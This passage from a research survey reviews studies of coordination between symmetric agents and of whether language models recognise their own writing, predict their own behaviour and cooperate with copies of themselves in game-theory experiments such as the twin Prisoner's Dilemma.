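Neither method works everywhere. In a cooking game, learned symmetries raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. High-entropy training fails when the best symmetric plan depends on a reliable partner. Suppose Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off without losing points, but strangers don't know which signal means "cat". She can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, for a total of 7, or end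 the game for 1. High-entropy training learns to show the animal. If showing it takes 8 points instead, that plan still earns 2, but the learner ends the game for 1 because Bob guesses too randomly during training to make showing the animal worthwhile.

### Teams that run one program

Symmetry sometimes comes from the agents, as when a company installs one program in every vehicle or trains one network for the whole team. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) describe two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The company earns 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they go for the same one. If each taxi chooses "work" with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $1 + 2p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at $p = 1/2$.

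Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because if the other taxi tosses a fair coin, both choices earn 1.5. Emmons and colleagues proved a general result for teams with a shared payoff. If no small change made by all the symmetric players together would improve the team's strategy, then no player can improve it alone. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action. Then all the symmetric players could shift a tiny amount of probability to that action. Almost always, at most one player's action would change, so the team would gain on average, which contradicts the assumption that no small joint change would help.

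The result resembles the one for the absent-minded driver, who has no reason to deviate from his best plan at either exit. Tewolde and colleagues see no sharp distinction between a forgetful agent, several copies of one agent, and symmetric agents that must play the same way.

If one taxi starts to favour "work", the other strictly prefers "home", and the two can gradually come to divide the jobs and earn 2. But if separate owners both adjust their taxis towards "work", the payoff falls below 1.5. In randomly generated games, the best symmetric strategy was unstable in this way 36% to 60% of the time, depending on the numbers of players and actions.

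### Following a partner's attention

Robustness to relabelling does not help agents coordinate when every option is interchangeable and they learn nothing about each other before choosing. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, isolate this case in a five-card game. Two agents have seven steps to deliberate, then each privately chooses a card, and they earn 1 if the cards match. The researchers shuffle colours and positions separately for each agent in training. Other-play stays at chance, 0.2, because no card stands out.

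Their method, MATE, gives the agents something to coordinate on within the episode. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how strongly it weights each part of the image. At every step, each agent receives its partner's previous map, translated into the receiving agent's labels. An extra training objective rewards each agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. If one agent happens to look slightly more at the third card, the other can look there too, and over the seven steps they converge.

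MATE scored 0.872 in self-play and 0.823 in cross-play. Without other-play, the agents scored perfectly with their training partners but at chance with strangers. Removing either the partner's map or the objective about objects also left the agents at chance. The comparison with plain other-play is uneven because agents trained that way receive no information about their partner in this game. It is less informative than the finding that the partner's map doesn't help strangers coordinate unless training also ties attention to objects.

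In a foraging game where both agents have to collect each apple together, MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for standard training. In the cooking game it scored 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 125.3 for high-entropy training and 116.8 for other-play, but these leads are small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. The method needs an object detector during training, and Benintendi and colleagues tested it only with AI partners. Each agent must also reveal part of its internal processing in a format the other can read, so rival companies would first have to agree on one for their agents to use.

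### Robustness without recognition

None of these trained agents has been shown to recognise a symmetric counterpart. The designer knows that the partner is in an equivalent position and was trained by the same method, and builds that knowledge into the training objective, so the finished agent doesn't need it. In the lever game, the agent pulls the odd lever whether its partner is a copy, an agent trained separately by other-play, or a machine that always pulls lever 3. The agents in the two-round game respond to their partner's last move, and MATE agents respond to their partner's attention. Both signals help to predict what the partner will choose, but they don't necessarily reveal what kind of agent it is.

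A language model can at least be told that its partner is a copy. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the animal guarantees a reward of 5. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, showed the animal about 75% of the time. When the prompt said that its partner was an identical instance of the same model, that rate fell to about 5%. Instead, the model turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

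The model had some reason to change its play, since two copies that find the same signal natural could earn 10. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean "cat" and coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2 acted as though it had such a convention, but it didn't have one. A model can use the fact that its partner is a copy only if it correctly predicts what it would do in the partner's place. More capable models aren't reliably better at this game. GPT-5.6 Sol shows the animal far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 shows it more often when it reasons for longer.

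Hayler and colleagues had more success when they added a short statement of general coordination principles to every model's prompt. Different models then consistently chose the safe option and earned 5 together, without needing to know who their partner was.

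## Language models tested on recognising and playing against themselves

GPT-5.2 changed its play when a prompt described its partner as an identical instance. Language models suit this kind of test because an experimenter can tell them who the other player is. They also resemble the theory's embedded agents more closely than most trained agents do. Developers first train a model to predict text, and the transcript of a task contains both the model's actions and its observations, so one network predicts both, like the mixtures over universes described earlier. Developers then train the model further with rewards, and companies run many copies of it at once.

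A model may be able to recognise its own writing, believe a statement that the other player is a copy, or change its play because of that belief. Success at one implies little about the others. A model may cooperate when told it is playing itself even if it can't recognise its own writing, or defect even if it believes what it was told.

### Picking out one's own text

Two studies from 2024 seemed to disagree about whether models recognise their own writing. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found that models could to some extent tell their own outputs from those of people and other models, and fine-tuning made them very good at it. Models that recognised their own text also tended to prefer it. Davidson and colleagues had each model answer security questions and later pick its own answer from a set. They found no consistent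 self-recognition, because models chose the answer they considered best, regardless of its source.

The two findings are compatible, because a model that considers its own answers the best will appear to recognise itself when it chooses the best answer. Style is another possible explanation. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues in which the chat version of a small Llama 3 model recognised its own text on several tasks, while the base version, trained only to predict text, did poorly. Chat training gives a model a characteristic style, which may be what it recognises. The same researchers found a pattern in the network's internal activity that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny writing almost any text.

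*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. All ten then judged every text in two separate tasks. In one, they answered yes or no to whether they had written it. In the other, they chose its author from a list of the ten models.

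Only a tenth of the texts were a model's own, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Accuracy below 90% doesn't by itself rule out recognition. A model that answered "yes" for 80% of its own texts and 15% of the others would be 84.5% accurate, although it would clearly be telling them apart. The F1 score is more informative because it combines the share of a model's own texts that get a "yes" with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. The model in this example would have an F1 score of 51%, and one that always answered "yes" would get 18%. All ten models tested scored below 30%.

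When choosing from the list, the models were right 10.3% of the time on one set of texts and 10.9% on the other, against 10% for guessing. On the long texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it identified all its own texts without showing any ability to recognise them. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with the GPT and Claude families. GPT-5 once ruled itself out as the author because, according to its training data, GPT-5 had not yet been released.

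These models are now well behind the best, so we can learn little from their scores about what current systems could do. The test may also leave a model without its best evidence that it wrote a text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can distinguish replies they intended from words an experimenter inserted, apparently by comparing the text with their earlier internal activity. A model shown its own text in a new conversation has no such activity to compare it with.

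A model asked to identify its own writing could rely on familiarity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a model should predict its own text better than text written by people. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared models' summaries of news articles with summaries by people. For Ministral 3 8B, the expected pattern was largely reversed, and the human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than its own. A model that claimed the most familiar text would therefore often be wrong. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify authorship from a model's internal activity. Such a classifier can show that the network contains information about who wrote a text, but the model may not use that information when asked who wrote it.

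### Predicting one's own behaviour

Recognising a copy is most useful to an agent that can predict what it would do in the copy's place. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. Across nine sets of tests, the researchers measured how often models did things such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, and asked the models to predict those rates. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions.

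Even the better result did not show self-knowledge. Answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched it at least as well as the model's own did. Larger models showed no clear advantage specific to predicting themselves. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its behaviour taught it some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

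Models that predict their own behaviour poorly are at a disadvantage in the "cat" or "dog" signalling game. This matters less in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where a model only has to expect its copy to make the same choice it does.

### What a model counts as itself

Telling a language model "you are playing yourself" is ambiguous, because "yourself" could mean the trained weights, the current conversation, or the character the model usually presents. A second instance with a hostile prompt is the same agent if "yourself" means the weights, but it may be a different agent if "yourself" means the character. In that second sense, a later model with the same manner may count as the same agent.

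*Models differ in identity propensities* reports two experiments on which of these descriptions models prefer. In the first, a system prompt gave each of 15 models one of seven identities, and the model then rated switching to each of the others from −2 to +2. The identity based on the weights averaged +0.59, and the one based on the character averaged +0.58. A reworded version of the weights identity also averaged +0.58, so the models were responding to more than the phrasing. Membership of a research programme averaged −0.81, and a description that contradicted itself averaged −1.72.

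The second experiment compared six boundaries for the self in 13 models: the weights, the current conversation, the character, all running instances together, the whole family of versions, and the model with its tools and memory. When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant with a certain name, 11 of the 13 rated the character highest. But these preferences were easy to change. When a prompt assigned a model one of the six boundaries, the model chose to keep it in 75% to 96% of trials, depending on the boundary.

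Models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the family of versions at 4.4 out of 5 and the weights at 2.6. GPT-4o was the most favourable to identifying with all running instances together, whereas GPT-5.2 never chose to keep that identity. Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, and the researchers warn that this may explain some of the preferences. The ratings show which self-descriptions a model endorses, but not whether it would treat another instance as itself when points are at stake.

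### Naming the opponent in a public goods game

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models play when the prompt gives the opponent the model's own name. They used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, every player receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally. In the two-player version, a player who contributes $C$ when the total contribution is $T$ therefore gets

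$$(10 - C) + 0.8\,T.$$

Each contributed point returns 0.8 to the player who contributes it. A selfish player in a single round therefore does best to contribute nothing, but if both players contribute everything, they get 16 each instead of 10. A player whose copy matches every contribution gets back 1.6 for each point. An evidential agent expects to gain from contributing even if the match is looser, as long as each extra point it contributes is evidence of more than a quarter of a point extra from the other player.

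GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Each model's prompt instructed it to prioritise collective welfare, instructed it to maximise its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. The prompt also called the opponent either "another AI agent" or, falsely in these two-player games, by the model's own name. For example, GPT-4o's prompt might say that it was playing GPT-4o when its opponent was Claude Sonnet 4. Each pair played 100 games for every combination of prompts.

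Long and Teplica then repeated the study with reworded prompts. The new prompts named the opponent only at the start instead of in every round, and did not ask the models to explain their reasoning before contributing. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when the prompt used its own name, averaged over the opponent's three possible instructions.

| Model | Collective, original | Neutral, original | Selfish, original | Collective, reworded | Neutral, reworded | Selfish, reworded |
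|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.4 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.3 | +3.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In the original study, when models saw their own names, all except Llama 4 contributed more under the selfish instruction and less under the collective one. The gap was already 2 to 3 points in the first round, before either player could react to the other. Long and Teplica suggest that a model may become wary when it assumes its opponent has abilities like its own. They also note that the models rarely mentioned playing themselves in their reasoning, so the cause remains uncertain.

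Recognising a copy doesn't explain this pattern well. It could give a selfish evidential agent a reason to contribute more, but wouldn't lead an agent that cares about the group to contribute less. The increases under the selfish instruction also disappeared in the second study. Some significant differences remained after the rewording, as Long and Teplica emphasise, but the average effects became much smaller and several changed direction.

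The experiment also had no condition that named a different model, so it could not distinguish the effect of a model reading its own name from the effect of reading any model's name. The prompt did not say that the name was the player's own, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not always recognise it as such. In one game it noted the name "Claude Sonnet 4" and reasoned, "this suggests I'm playing against another AI".

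In a third study, four instances of one model actually played each other, all with the same instruction. The opponents were copies in both conditions, but the models were told this in only one, so the comparison measures the effect of being told, not whether the models could recognise their copies unaided. When told, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more under the collective instruction, the reverse of its earlier response. Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more under the selfish instruction, and also more under the collective one for the first five rounds. Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more under the collective instruction but stopped contributing earlier under the selfish one. GPT-4o showed no significant effect.

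### One-shot games with a stated similarity

A one-shot game is easier to interpret because the players have no later rounds to consider. Kundu and colleagues, who found that models often accepted even random similarity scores, had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each model was first told that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

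The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the evidential thresholds are again 50% if an agent that doesn't copy the choice defects regardless, and 75% if it does the opposite. Both readings appeared in the models' reasoning, but the first was more common. There were also frequent references to maximising their own payoff and few to the welfare of both players. As the stated similarity rose, the argument that similar reasoners would make the same choice became more common.

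GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, including 100%. Its reasoning usually treated the other agent as a separate decision maker whose choice it could not affect, as a causal agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices were harder to explain. It cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity and in none above that level. But when the prompt also named the test behind the similarity score, its cooperation rose steadily with similarity. Each percentage comes from only ten trials, so small differences mean little.

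Kundu and colleagues also had five models play with similarity scores based on how often their answers to a difficult exam agreed. The models nearly always defected and earned 1.02 points on average, where mutual defection earns each player 1 point and mutual cooperation earns 2. With the models' own, much higher ratings of their similarity, the average was 1.62. Overestimating similarity earned the models more points here because both players did it, but a player that recognised the ratings were too high could have exploited the others.

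### Training a model against its own copies

Reward training can change how a model acts on the knowledge that it faces a copy. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, on 32 versions of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The versions had settings such as fishing boats, market stalls and motor racing, and the prompts described the other player as another instance of the same model. In many of them, each player scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 2 and a lone cooperator −1.

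The model produced 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer earned its average payoff against the other 15. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, a cooperating answer scores $(11-4)/15$, or 0.47, a defecting answer scores $24/15$, or 1.6, and the group averages 0.75. Training made answers that scored above the average more likely, so it favoured defection even though a group of 16 cooperators would have averaged 1. This result is expected from the earlier analysis of policy gradients that credit an agent only for its own action.

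After 70 steps of training, Kimi defected. In one published example, it still noted that the other vendor was the same model with the same weights reading the same sheet. Before training, it had used this fact to argue for cooperation, but now it called defection the dominant strategy.

The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as correct in open-ended questioning. On 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from favouring only evidential decision theory to favouring only causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 samples. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory more, so training against copies might counteract that trend.

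Some of the training prompts paid a lone defector 10 instead of 2. If two copies sample their answers independently and each cooperates with probability $p$, their average payoff in these versions is $9p - 8p^2$. Always cooperating earns 1, but cooperating 9/16 of the time earns about 2.5, so even an agent that wanted the best joint policy would defect fairly often. The researchers also acknowledge that companies are unlikely to train models on anything so close to the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the effect may be weaker in more realistic settings.

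### Niceness, wording and remembered puzzles

Two copies of a generally cooperative model will often cooperate without either recognising the other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) had 25 models play 38 games against themselves, each other and fixed strategies. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation, and rates could change greatly from one version to the next.

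The final round of a ten-round game is the most revealing, because a player can no longer gain by keeping the other's trust. Across all types of opponent, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated in more than half of the earlier rounds. High cooperation between two instances of Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore be weak evidence that they had recognised each other.

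General niceness is less of a problem in one-shot games, where *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect. The Kundu team's trials without a similarity score agree with this result. If such a model starts to cooperate after reading that it faces a copy, something in the prompt must have caused the change.

Whether a model cooperates may depend on incidental details. Kundu's team found that some models cooperated much less when the prompt gave the same information as a difference instead of a similarity. Three models cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared how cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs in five models. In six of the ten pairs of models, cooperation tended to change in opposite directions. Averaging over models can therefore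 hide large effects of a change that shouldn't matter to a rational player.

Memory of published puzzles is harder to rule out. The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma has been a standard example in philosophy for decades, and the text models learn from contains many discussions of it. Before its training, Kimi wrote in one answer that many similar puzzles for language models "are designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy". After training, its opinions also depended on whether the question mentioned LessWrong, an online forum whose members mostly favour cooperation. It agreed in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but never agreed that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game.

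An experimenter can separate several of these explanations by independently varying whether the other player is the same model and whether it will reach the same conclusion. Each explanation predicts more cooperation in a different set of the four resulting conditions.

| Reason for cooperating | Conditions in which cooperation should rise |
|---|---|
| General niceness | All four |
| A response to the model's own name or the word "yourself" | Both with the same model |
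| Treating one's choice as evidence of the other's | Both in which the other player will reach the same conclusion |

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions, Za, Panos and Čuhel found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. What looked like self-recognition in these games was therefore a response to the expected correlation, not to identity. An evidential agent would behave this way, but a model that had learned the standard answer to the puzzle could too, so the comparison should also be made in unfamiliar games.

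If the prompt identifies the other player, the model does not have to recognise it. To test recognition, an experimenter could leave the other player's identity out of the prompt, let the model observe that player's choices or reasoning, and secretly replace the copy with a different agent in half the trials. The replacement would have to cooperate as often as the copy, because otherwise the model could be responding to how cooperative its opponent was. Matching choices would not be enough to show recognition, since two instances of GPT-5 Nano that each cooperated independently 1.5% of the time would make the same choice in 97% of games.
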